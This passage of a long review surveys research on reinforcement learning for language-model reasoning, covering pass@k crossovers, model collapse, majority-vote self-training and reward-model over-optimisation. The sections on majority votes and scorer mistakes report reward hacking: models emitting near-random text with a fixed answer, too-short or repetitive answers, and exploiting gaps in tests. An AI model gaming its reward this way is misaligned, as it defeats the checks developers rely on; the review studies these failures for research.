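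The large gains in accuracy were mostly on questions that the base model could already answer if given enough attempts. On a difficult graph-colouring task, an earlier version of ProRL answered 96 per cent of questions correctly at the first attempt, compared with 12 per cent for its base model, but both reached 100 per cent with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28 per cent with one attempt and the base model 4 per cent. With 1,024 attempts, the base model scored higher, at 40 per cent compared with 30 per cent for ProRL.

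### How solid the crossover is

Yang tested whether published crossovers were larger than chance would produce. Neighbouring points on a pass@k curve are calculated from the same sampled answers, so a dozen points where the difference between two curves is below zero aren't a dozen independent pieces of evidence. He therefore counted a crossover only if a confidence band around the whole difference curve showed both an early gain and a later loss.

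He tested nine public models with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Only one met this standard, and it no longer did once he corrected for the number of tests. The nine included four of the models that Yue and colleagues had used. The curves for all four visibly crossed those of their base models, but the evidence for three of the crossings was too weak to meet the standard.

The limit on answer length also affected the results, because base models often ramble and the marking program counts an unfinished answer as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ran out of tokens in 12 per cent of its answers and its base model in 31 per cent. The base model did not overtake DeepScaleR at that limit. It did at 32,000 tokens, when it finished nearly all its answers.

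Yang then used the 32,000-token limit on 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training data. DeepScaleR and ProRL, both with 1.5 billion parameters, began to fall behind their base model somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts. DeepScaleR was 7.6 percentage points ahead at one attempt and 2.0 behind at 128. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss.

Failing to confirm a crossover doesn't rule one out. Yang estimates that his test on 1,000 problems had only about a one in five chance of detecting a small loss like ProRL's under the 16,000-token limit. In his own controlled runs, four models trained with GRPO all fell behind their base near 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096, while a version trained by supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout. When Wu and colleagues trained one model both ways on the same data, fine-tuning maintained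 or increased the number of problems solved in 256 attempts on all six tests, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four.

These results support the crossover in some models, but Yang explains it differently. He found that performance on hard problems improved on average. This does not fit the usual explanation that reinforcement learning simply favours what the base model did often, which would make easy problems easier and hard ones harder. The losses came from 2 to 3 per cent of the problems that the base model could solve, which the trained model got wrong every time.

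Training can have opposite effects on problems that the base model solves equally often. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. The ProRL model succeeded in 105 attempts on one problem and in none on the other. On problems like the second, the trained models usually finished their reasoning and repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. Even when Yang gave a model up to 4,096 tokens of correct reasoning to start from, it still failed to solve most of them.

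When a model gets worse at problems it already solved only rarely, its accuracy on a single attempt barely changes. If the chance of solving a problem falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, pass@1 drops by less than a percentage point, but pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, falls from 92 to 2.5 per cent. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tested a method meant to preserve the model's ability to solve problems that the base model solves only rarely. Most of the method's advantage over ordinary training came from preserving that ability. The experiments covered one family of models and two mathematics tests.

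### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The base model's lead at large k may also come partly from faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer by chance, because many mathematics tests check only the final answer. If this happens once in 200 attempts on average, the probability of it happening at least once in 1,024 attempts is 99 per cent.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an answer as correct only if its reasoning was also correct. They used another language model to judge the reasoning and checked the judge's reliability by hand. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning beat its base model at every k up to 1,024.

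They also explain how a reward for the final answer can improve the reasoning. Let α be the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, β₀ the chance that incorrect reasoning does, and c the share of answers with correct reasoning. With large groups of answers, GRPO gives correct reasoning an average advantage of

(1 − c)(α − β₀)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. If α is 0.9, β₀ is 0.2 and c is 0.3, the average advantage is about +1.0 for correct reasoning and −0.43 for incorrect reasoning. Training therefore favours correct reasoning even though the checker never looks at it.

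This requires α to exceed β₀, which may not hold on problems that are too hard for the model. A lucky guess may then be the only attempt to earn a reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports cases of this in small models trained on single problems. On one geometry problem, the model wrote the final answer, 40, with no reasoning, and the checker rewarded it. Training on individual hard problems sometimes made the model worse than before.

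Wen and colleagues' objection weakens but doesn't remove the evidence from mathematics. Yue and colleagues had anticipated it and checked the reasoning by hand for the hardest problems that the models could solve. Of 25 such GSM8K problems that the base model got right, 24 had at least one correct solution with valid reasoning. On the AIME, the same was true of 5 of 6 problems, excluding one unclear case. The crossover also appeared in programming, where guesses rarely pass the full set of tests. An automatic judge also makes mistakes, and it has more chances to approve a bad solution when a model makes 1,024 attempts.

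### Combining skills

A model might be able to do two things separately but not one after the other. If it learns to combine them, it gains something useful without learning any new component skill. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that reinforcement learning can teach models to do this.

Yuan and colleagues used tasks in which a model predicts what happens to a string of letters. For example, if f reverses a string and g writes it twice, then f(g("ab")) is "baba". A developer can choose rules that won't have appeared in the model's pretraining data, and a program can check the result exactly. They consider the combinations that their models learned to be new skills.

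*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a less favourable result for chains of arithmetic problems, in which each part uses the result of the one before. The researchers first fine-tuned models on the individual operations, then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts. If the fine-tuning data included some two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to longer ones. Without two-part chains, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the models could do every operation separately.

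A theory by Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, suggests how both results could occur. In their simplified model, a language model already has a set of skills and has to learn which to use at each step. For every possible choice, they define a ratio:

P(final answer correct | the model makes this choice) / P(final answer correct | it makes another)

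Reinforcement learning makes a choice more likely if that choice raises the chance of a correct answer, and less likely if it lowers it. Suppose that carrying a digit in a long addition raises the chance of a correct total from 5 to 20 per cent. The model then learns to carry. But if the model makes so many other mistakes that the total is almost always wrong anyway, carrying hardly affects the result, and the model gets little or no useful feedback about it.

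If the correct choice has a clear advantage at every step, the number of training updates needed grows with the square of the chain's length. Without that advantage, training can take exponentially long or settle on the wrong combination. The two-part chains in the fine-tuning data may have made the model good enough for its choices to affect the result. This is only a possible explanation because the experiments also used different tasks and models.

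Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, propose a simpler explanation of how models come to solve long problems. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each right 30 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it solves the whole problem 0.24 per cent of the time (0.3⁵). If its accuracy on each step rises to 70 per cent, it solves the whole problem 17 per cent of the time, about seventy times as often, even though it has only become more reliable at steps it could already do.

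To test this, the researchers invented four sets of symbols with their own rules of calculation. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 12,800 problems with a single operation and tested them on problems with two to five. The models solved some of the longer problems that they had previously failed on every attempt. Accuracy on whole problems correlated with the product of the accuracies on the separate steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. But some skills got worse, because training maximises the average score, which can rise even when performance on a few problems falls.

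Whether the longer solutions count as new depends on how low a success rate counts as inability. Wang and colleagues set the threshold at about 2.3 per cent, because 128 failures in a row are consistent with any rate up to roughly that level. A model with a success rate of 0.24 per cent would probably fail all 128 attempts, but it would have about a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024, so by Yue and colleagues' standard it could already solve the problem.

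### Training at the edge of what a model can do

Some experiments find gains that persist even when models get many attempts at each question. In Wu and colleagues' tests, ProRL kept its lead over the base model up to the largest number of attempts shown on three tasks, including the planning task BoxNet and a larger graph-colouring task. Of the 48 questions that its later version newly solved, 39 were outside mathematics. These results fit what ProRL's developers argue, which is that gains are larger in fields where the base model has had less practice and that earlier experiments stopped training too soon.

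Longer training can also reduce coverage, however. Wu and colleagues tracked models during training and found that coverage of two mathematics tests rose at first but ended below where it started. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some the model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but as training continued, the model stopped solving a growing number of others.

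They then restricted the updates to problems with a particular success rate. Training only on the hardest problems, those with no successes in eight attempts, raised pass@256 above the base model's. Training on problems with higher success rates could lower it, and easier problems could lower it more. Total pass@256 can therefore fall even when training on hard problems produces gains, because repeated training on easy problems causes losses.

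The model also learns least from hard problems, because GRPO gets no signal when every answer in a group fails. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) cites a controlled experiment in which reinforcement learning worked best on problems at the edge of a model's competence, which it couldn't already solve but didn't find impossible. A curriculum can keep training near that edge as the model improves.

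Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried this with five models. In each of three rounds, they sampled up to 256 answers to find problems near the limit of the model's ability. They chose ten that the model solved only after many attempts and ten that it narrowly failed to solve. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked reasoning for these 20 problems, then trained it with ordinary GRPO on a wider set of suitably difficult problems.

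Averaged over three mathematics tests, the method raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while plain reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. The gain is large for so few examples, but it does not show that a model can extend its abilities by itself, because a teacher supplied the missing solutions. The method uses imitation to get a first success and reinforcement learning to make that success reliable.

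### What training changes in the model

Pass@k measures what a model achieves. To find the changes that cause the improvement, researchers edit the model's answers as it writes them or examine the activity inside its network.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran a base model and its trained version side by side on 120 AIME problems. Both were versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. When the most probable next token differed between the two models, the researchers used the trained model's token. Otherwise, they sampled from the base model.

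| What wrote the answers | Correct at the first attempt (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 |
| Base model, starting with the word "Alright" | 13.2 |
| The same start, with the base model's top choice at disagreements | 14.7 |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice at disagreements | 18.4 |
| Trained model | 19.3 |

When the trained model supplied only about 4 per cent of the tokens and the base model supplied the rest, the combination recovered 90.5 per cent of the trained model's advantage over the base model. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35 per cent. Inserting words like "Wait" according to fixed rules didn't reproduce the rest, so the improvement depended on which tokens the trained model produced at particular points.

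This suggests that the base model can already write most of a good solution and needs help with certain decisions. But 4 per cent of an answer averaging 6,217 tokens is about 250 decisions, and the base model doesn't identify which ones to change. Each borrowed token also affects everything the base model writes after it. Similarly, a chess player who received advice on one move in 25 might play much better, but giving that advice could still take a great deal of skill.

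The mixed system also solved more problems when given 256 attempts at each, with a pass@256 of 67.5 per cent compared with 61.4 for the trained model. Reinforcement learning therefore removes more variety than the gain in accuracy requires. The mixed system has to run both models at every step, so each attempt takes more compute.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether sharpening alone could explain the gain. They sampled whole answers from the base model, strongly favouring those to which the model already gave high probability. On the easier problems in MATH-500, this raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points, but the trained models were still roughly 10 points ahead. On the AIME it brought no consistent improvement. The sampling method is only approximate and often produced repetitive or unfinished answers, so a better method might raise accuracy further. Still, the result counts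 against the idea that reinforcement learning only strengthens the base model's existing preferences. The checker adds information about which answers are right that the base model's probabilities don't always contain.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, at 13 points during reinforcement learning. They planted arithmetic mistakes in its solutions and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the mistakes from the model's internal activity. If training improved how the model represents errors internally, the probes should have become more accurate.

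For one type of mistake, the probes' scores stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 at all 13 points in training, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores for two other types were equally flat. Another probe could distinguish early versions of the model from late ones with a score of 0.93, but only from the activity at the final answer. Bangera and Gupta conclude that training changes the model's outputs but not its reasoning.

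The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The first version tested had already been through 200 steps of reinforcement learning, and accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent after that, so there may have been little internal change to find. Pass@256 rose from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent, which the researchers take as proof that the knowledge was already there, but on a sample of 128 problems this is a difference of only three. The probes also measured one kind of information about one kind of mistake, and a model could get better at planning a solution without representing arithmetic errors any differently.

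In the study that trained models on single problems, the models did change internally. The researchers followed the same features through training using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into many separate features. Easy problems strengthened features linked to basic calculation and direct answers, and weakened those linked to careful reasoning. Hard problems did roughly the opposite, while problems of medium difficulty strengthened both calculation and reasoning. A stronger feature isn't necessarily a new one, so these results are compatible with a model that reuses the features it had before training and changes how much it relies on each.

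### What "already in the base model" means

A language model gives every possible token a probability above zero, so every finite text has some probability too, including correct proofs that nobody has found. In that sense, no training could add an answer. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large number of attempts, k, picking tokens uniformly at random would eventually produce a correct solution. AlphaGo Zero's random starting network likewise gave every legal move some probability, so it could have played any of its later games by chance.

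A claim that a model can answer a question is meaningful only for a stated number of attempts. Given k attempts, a model can usually find an answer whose probability on each attempt is well above 1/k, and will usually miss one whose probability is well below it. Wu and colleagues define a model's reach as the set of questions it answers correctly within a stated number of samples. The sampling method also matters. Yue and colleagues used a common setting that discards the least probable tokens at every step, which gives some answers a probability of zero.

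Suppose a model has a one in a billion chance of producing the correct answer on each attempt. In 1,024 attempts, it has about a one in a million chance of producing it. To have an even chance, it would need 693 million attempts, which would take 22 years at one second each. Something would also have to recognise the correct answer among the wrong ones. If training raises the probability to one in two, at least one of ten attempts will be correct 99.9 per cent of the time, so for anyone using the model, this is a new ability.

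A change of this size can come from making each step more reliable. If a solution needs 20 independent steps and the model gets each right 30 per cent of the time, it completes the whole solution about once in 29 billion attempts. At 95 per cent per step, it succeeds 36 per cent of the time. The model could already do every step before training, and it is accurate to describe the result as either greater reliability or a new ability.

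Yue and colleagues' main measurement is compatible with this, because they used realistic numbers of attempts. In the models they tested, the base model could already solve most of the problems that reinforcement learning improved, given a few hundred samples. Raising the success rate on a problem from 2 to 90 per cent makes a model much more reliable and saves a lot of computation, but the base model could have solved the same problem with repeated attempts and a checker. Some models do solve fewer problems at large k after reinforcement learning, though Yang's results suggest that these losses are smaller and less general than the original curves implied.

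The base model doesn't set a fixed upper limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve. Training has made some problems solvable that the base model failed thousands of times, although it usually made more problems unsolvable than solvable. The experiments on combining skills suggest how reinforcement learning could go much further, by making short steps reliable enough for long solutions to succeed. It still needs some success to learn from, either on the whole problem or on its parts.

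It is unclear how far these findings apply to the most capable systems. Wen and colleagues note that most experiments have used models with at most 32 billion parameters because of the cost. Many of the more detailed experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues trained for 100 steps, whereas the far larger DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400. The leading developers also use far more computation for reinforcement learning than DeepSeek did. They also train models to use tools and carry out tasks with many steps, which Yue and colleagues suggest might produce the new experience that the models in their own study lacked.

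The losses appear smaller in larger models. Yang found clear crossovers at 1.5 billion parameters but not at 7 billion, and Wu and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter models lost the fewest questions. But the models also differed in training methods and data, so size may not be the cause. The larger base models also solved a larger share of the questions, which left fewer for reinforcement learning to add. Outside researchers can't easily run the same comparison on the leading commercial models, because developers rarely release the version from before reinforcement learning.

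## Where improvement stalls, and why

Training a model on its own answers tends to bring large gains at first, then smaller ones and sometimes a decline. A flat accuracy curve doesn't show why. The model may no longer judge any of its answers bad enough to filter out, it may never sample a correct answer to the remaining problems, or it may keep generating problems it can already solve. The cause may also lie in the training data or the scorer, and these causes show up differently in a training run.

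### Training on unfiltered output

Suppose people write 1,000 texts, and 100 unusual expressions each appear in just one of them. A model learns these frequencies perfectly and writes 1,000 texts of its own at a temperature of 1. Each expression has a 0.1 per cent chance of appearing in any one text, so the chance that it appears in none of the 1,000 is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. About 37 of the 100 expressions therefore vanish.

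A second model trained only on these texts can't learn the missing expressions, and its own output will probably leave out some of the others. On average, about 53 are gone after two generations and 84 after ten. The remaining expressions have become more common by luck, even if they were no better than the ones that disappeared.

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety that results when models train repeatedly on unfiltered model output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described it in a 2024 *Nature* paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it mainly to a gradual loss of information about the real data.

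In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that most experiments on collapse discard the old data in every generation. On the internet, model-written text accumulates alongside the existing human text. They compared the two cases using simple children's stories and language models with 9 to 125 million parameters. They trained each new model from scratch, either on the previous model's output alone or on all the data so far, including the original stories.

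When each generation's data replaced the previous generation's, the models got steadily worse at predicting stories they hadn't trained on. They got worse faster when they wrote their stories at a low temperature, which makes rare words rarer. By the eighth generation, one model was writing nonsense such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When new data was added to the old instead, prediction error stayed level or fell.

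The accumulated datasets were also larger, so the researchers tried replacing the old data with equally large sets of new model output. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the original stories mattered. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote those stories, so the experiment doesn't show that the original data has to come from humans.

For simple linear models, they could work out the effect exactly. If each generation replaces the data, the error after n generations is n times the first model's error. If the data accumulates, the newest batch is only 1/i of the total at generation i, and its noise adds only 1/i² to the squared error. The total is then

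1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the first model's error, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 generations, the error has grown a hundredfold with replacement and by 63 per cent with accumulation.

Accumulation doesn't always work this well. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model that generates pictures of faces, accumulation only slowed the decline, and details such as glasses disappeared. Avoiding collapse is also a much weaker result than improvement. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work in which accumulating too much synthetic data left the final model worse than one trained on real data alone.

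In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) list reliable verification among the known remedies for collapse. They cite a paper by Feng and colleagues whose title includes the claim that scaling up with synthesised data "requires verification". Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of arithmetic questions correctly, and each generation trained on the previous one's unfiltered answers gets 2 per cent of the previously correct answers wrong. After ten generations, accuracy falls to 74 per cent. A checker that removes the wrong answers before each round of training stops these errors from building up.

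However, the checker doesn't preserve variety. A correct but unusual solution that appears once in 1,000 answers has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in the next 1,000. A model trained on filtered answers can therefore become more accurate while losing some of its rarer solutions, as in the experiments where pass@k fell at large k.

### Rewarding agreement

Majority-answer training filters answers by agreement rather than correctness. Shafayat and colleagues tested what happens when this training continues for a long time. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, wrote 32 answers to each problem and received a reward of 1 for every answer that matched the most common one.

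At first this worked about as well as training on the correct answers. The model's average accuracy on three sets of competition problems peaked at roughly double its level before training. On DAPO, a set of about 17,000 difficult practice problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while a model trained on the correct answers kept improving.

After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This maximizes the reward, because if a model answers "7" to everything, its answers always match the majority and it receives a reward of 1, compared with an average of 0.6 for a model whose answers match the majority 60 per cent of the time.

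The collapse was easy to see in the training records, though someone who tracked only the reward would have mistaken it for a breakthrough. The reward and the divergence from the original model both jumped suddenly, while accuracy on new problems fell.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain why the votes entrench mistakes. If p is the probability of the majority answer, the ideal result of one round with penalty β is a new probability p′ with

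p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) · p/(1 − p)

The correct answer doesn't appear in the formula, so the majority answer becomes more likely whether it is right or wrong. Real updates are much smaller, but they move the probability in the same direction. If each update raises the majority answer's odds by 10 per cent, an answer that starts at a probability of 40 per cent reaches about 99 per cent after 50 updates. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a similar proof.

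He and colleagues also tried to prevent the collapse by adjusting the training settings. They tested majority votes and four rewards based on the model's confidence, varying the temperature, the batch size, the penalty and the number of answers per question. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. The most stable combination they found lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found the same fragility in other models. With majority votes, only a mathematics model training on mathematics problems remained stable under prolonged training.

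The damage may not affect all of a model's abilities. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that models scored similarly on programming and general knowledge before and after their majority-vote training on mathematics collapsed. The paper suggests that the models had learned to insert a fixed final answer after reasoning that was still mostly orderly. Shafayat and colleagues instead saw near-random text, perhaps because the models were different.

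### Why wrong votes help at first

Training on the model's own votes sometimes matches training on correct answers, which is surprising if a vote can only reinforce the most common answer to each question. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain that all the questions in a batch change the same parameters, so each question affects the model's output on the others. In their measurements, a question's own label accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that question, and the other questions in the batch accounted for the rest.

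Suppose a batch has 256 questions and a quarter of the majority answers are wrong. Each of the 64 wrong labels adds an error of length 1 to the update. If these errors point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their sum has a length of about √64, or 8. Suppose also that each question would contribute 0.15 towards a shared, useful direction if its label were correct. Across all 256 questions, those contributions add up to about 38, which is larger than the combined error. If all 64 errors pointed the same way, their sum would have a length of 64 and would exceed the useful part.

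The researchers measured these directions in five models. After correcting for noise from the limited number of questions, they found that the update from majority votes pointed the same way as the update from correct answers, within the margin of error. They then deliberately flipped some of the correct labels. Flipping 20 per cent at random left the direction unchanged, but flipping 20 per cent according to answer length reduced the cosine between the two directions from 1 to 0.29, and flipping 31 per cent this way made it slightly negative. The direction therefore depends much more on what the errors have in common than on how many there are.

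This also explains how a model can correct answers that a vote would get wrong. One Qwen model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest problems in a standard mathematics test. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, its majority answer was right on 13 of those 66. A similar result came from He and colleagues, who trained a model on single problems where its most confident answer was usually wrong. The model then got two other problems right that it had previously got wrong.

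Correct labels still gave better results than majority votes. On the full 500-problem test, majority votes raised the accuracy of the model's most common answer from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent, while correct labels raised it to 84.5. The gap was much smaller for single-attempt accuracy, which rose 24 points with majority votes and 26 with correct labels. Wilson and colleagues also found that errors from successive steps added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Their runs were short and used one model, so the results explain the early success of majority votes but not the collapse hundreds of steps later.

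Shafayat and colleagues propose three remedies, the simplest of which is to stop training early. Holding out 1 per cent of DAPO with known answers was enough to find a stopping point close to peak performance on every test. Another remedy is to train on easier problems, where the model's most common answer is more often right. Training on the easiest third of DAPO prevented collapse for three passes through the data and reached about the same accuracy as training on the whole set with correct answers. Developers can identify the easiest problems by how strongly the model's answers agree, so they don't need known answers.

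The remaining remedy is to use the original model's votes as fixed labels. The model then gains nothing by giving every question the same answer. Training with these labels stayed stable at a similar level of accuracy. Wilson and colleagues found that fixed labels were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but moved the model much less in the useful direction. Fixed labels may therefore slow early learning but still be safer for a long training run.

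Very small datasets are also fairly safe. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of a single contest, the model soon gave the same answer every time it attempted a given problem. This made all the advantages zero, so training stopped changing the model before it could collapse.

### Exploiting a scorer's mistakes

A reward model learns from a limited set of answers that people have ranked. Reinforcement learning then moves the language model towards answers unlike any in that set. Pan and colleagues point out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so a reward model must score many texts that resemble nothing it learned from. Even a small change in wording can alter the score considerably. Over-optimisation happens when training continues to raise the score after the real quality of the answers has started to fall.

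Training can make a rare mistake common. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a model's answers has a feature that the reward model overrates. These answers score 5 points more than the rest, even though people would find them worse. In the ideal case, training with penalty β multiplies their odds by e^(5/β). They then make up 1.2 per cent of the model's answers with β = 2, 13 per cent with β = 1, and 96 per cent with β = 0.5. The reward model is the same each time, and someone checking it on the original model's answers would have found it wrong only once in 1,000.

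Wilson and colleagues measured this kind of error in a reward model with 3 billion parameters. Before any training, the update based on its scores had a cosine of 0.982 with the update based on correct answers. This means that for every 100 units the model moves in the right direction, it moves about 19 sideways. Unlike the errors in majority votes, these errors were similar across questions, so a larger batch would not cancel them. The measurement doesn't show how far the model would drift over a full training run.

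Reward hacking takes different forms depending on the score, even among scores that measure a model's confidence. When He and colleagues rewarded a model for the probability of its whole answer, the answers became too short. When they rewarded low average uncertainty per token, the model repeated itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. Developers therefore need to track the length and variety of the answers as well as the score.

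Using another language model as the judge removes some mistakes but introduces others. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that such judges favour their own writing, and that their verdicts on two answers can depend on the order in which the answers appear. Randomising the order can cancel the order bias. The bias towards their own writing is harder to remove because it affects every question in the same way.

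A penalty for moving away from the original model delays over-optimisation, and so does using the reward model only briefly, as DeepSeek did with R1. A more lasting remedy is a scorer that doesn't depend on the model. He et al. argue that a compiler does not become less reliable as the model improves. In experiments with problems that are easy to check, they saw steady improvement without the usual collapse, though they call this evidence preliminary. But a program's tests also have gaps, which a model can learn to exploit.

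### What human raters can recognise

People also make mistakes when they score a model's answers. Silver and Sutton believe that ratings given before the results are known usually put "an impenetrable ceiling" on a model's performance. If doctors rate treatment A above treatment B but patients would recover faster with B, training on the doctors' ratings makes the model recommend A, and more training makes it do so more consistently.

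People can judge work they couldn't produce. A mathematician, for example, can follow a proof that took someone else years to find. Human ratings therefore limit a model to what the raters can recognise as good, which may be far better than what they could do themselves.

How much easier it is to judge an answer than to produce one depends on the task. Proofs are well suited to checking because the evidence is written down. Judging who is winning a game of Go is harder, since it takes much of the same skill as playing. Business plans and courses of treatment are also hard to judge because their quality may not be clear for years.

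Using several raters helps only if their mistakes differ. If each of 11 raters independently picks the better of two plans 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right 92 per cent of the time. If the worse plan appeals to a common misconception and each rater picks correctly only 30 per cent of the time, the majority is right just 8 per cent of the time. Most raters may often misjudge the best strategies, since an idea that experts readily recognised as good would probably already be in use.

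Silver and Sutton cite no measurement of the ceiling. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's experiments in which weaker models taught stronger ones. The students almost always outperformed their teachers, so the teachers' ability was not an absolute limit. But when the task was to predict which chatbot reply people would prefer, the students closed little of the gap between their teachers' performance and what they could have achieved with correct labels.

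This kind of plateau is hard to notice because the ratings keep rising. People can detect it only by measuring results, such as how quickly patients recover. Silver and Sutton propose using those results as the reward. People can still provide them, for example by reporting whether a cake tasted good or a headache went away after they followed the model's advice. An expert who only reads the recipe has to guess how the cake will taste.

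A measured result can also be a poor reward. A fitness assistant rewarded only for lowering a user's resting heart rate might recommend medication instead of exercise. To address this, Silver and Sutton suggest that a network combine several measurements into a reward suited to the user's goal, and that the user's satisfaction gradually correct the combination. This is an untested sketch, and it relies on users noticing when something has gone wrong.

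### Harder problems and other kinds of work

Even with a perfect scorer, what a model learns may not carry over to other problems. Qi and colleagues could control the difficulty of the puzzles about truth-tellers and liars by changing the number of people. A puzzle with n people has 2ⁿ possible solutions, so the number grows from 4 with two people and 8 with three to 256 with eight. They trained Gemma models of different sizes on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with more.

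| Model size and training | 2–3 people (% solved) | 4–5 people (% solved) | 6–8 people (% solved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion: none | 20.9 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| 1 billion: own verdicts | 23.8 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 billion: correct answers | 32.6 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| 4 billion: none | 62.0 | 31.0 | 10.3 |
| 4 billion: own verdicts | 70.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 |
| 4 billion: correct answers | 78.4 | 52.7 | 21.4 |
| 12 billion: none | 77.7 | 51.9 | 24.4 |
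| 12 billion: own verdicts, with revised solutions | 84.8 | 58.7 | 27.5 |
| 12 billion: correct answers | 86.8 | 60.3 | 27.0 |

The 4-billion-parameter model gained 14 points on puzzles with four or five people, which it had never practised, so some of the skill carried over. But even with correct answers, it failed almost four fifths of the largest puzzles, and the 12-billion-parameter model failed nearly three quarters. Better scoring alone could not fix this, because the models were practising on puzzles that were too easy.

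Harder practice helped more when the scores were correct. After a first round on small puzzles, scored using its own verdicts, the 4-billion-parameter model trained on puzzles with four or five people. Its accuracy on the largest puzzles reached 20.6 per cent using its own verdicts as scores and 29.8 per cent using correct answers to score it. With its own verdicts, the model also did better when it started with small puzzles, reaching 44.8 per cent overall accuracy, compared with at most 41.1 per cent when it practised on small and medium puzzles together.

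Part of the difference between model sizes comes from how well each model judged solutions. Qi and colleagues gave the models 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 26 of the correct ones and 21 of the incorrect ones, barely better than chance. After one round, it accepted 31 correct and 9 incorrect solutions. The smallest model improved less, going from 16 correct and 15 incorrect to 18 correct and 11 incorrect. It rejected most correct solutions, so it had few good examples to learn from.

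Asking a model to revise its work can also make the work worse. In a sample of 100 solutions, one round of revision by the 4-billion-parameter model corrected 27 wrong solutions but introduced errors into 12 correct ones. The smallest model spoiled about as many solutions as it corrected, which helps explain why revision didn't improve its results.

The gains came mostly from greater reliability. Three rounds of training on its own verdicts made the 4-billion-parameter model much more accurate on the first attempt, but the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 78.0 to 78.8 per cent.

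Qi and colleagues then trained the same model on about 20,000 varied reasoning questions, including proofs and science questions that no simple program can check. The gains were much smaller. Accuracy rose from 75.8 to 77.4 per cent on MATH problems and from 84.5 to 87.4 per cent on word problems with tables, but fell slightly on school mathematics. Doubling the training examples to 40,000 helped little and made some results worse. The researchers suspect that the model couldn't distinguish sound arguments from plausible but flawed ones, though they note that the mix of questions may also have contributed.

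Two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, trained with Absolute Zero on programming problems they generated themselves, solved 5.1 and 8.5 per cent of the truth-teller puzzles. Qwen's ordinary assistant model of the same size, trained without Absolute Zero, solved 18.1 per cent. A model can therefore become much better at programming problems and still solve few logic puzzles. The comparison doesn't show that programming practice made the models worse at logic, because the assistant model had received other training that the Absolute Zero models lacked.

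Other evidence on transfer is mixed. Mathematics practice raised R-Zero's scores on general reasoning tests, but in Cheng and colleagues' experiments it helped one model with planning and harmed another. These tests all have answers that a program can check, so they don't show whether practice in mathematics and code improves advice or essays.

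## Results that no human had produced

People already knew the answers to the tests used in the self-improvement experiments, so even a perfect score couldn't show that a model had gone beyond human knowledge. Solving an open problem can show this, as long as someone confirms that the solution is correct and that nobody had found it before.

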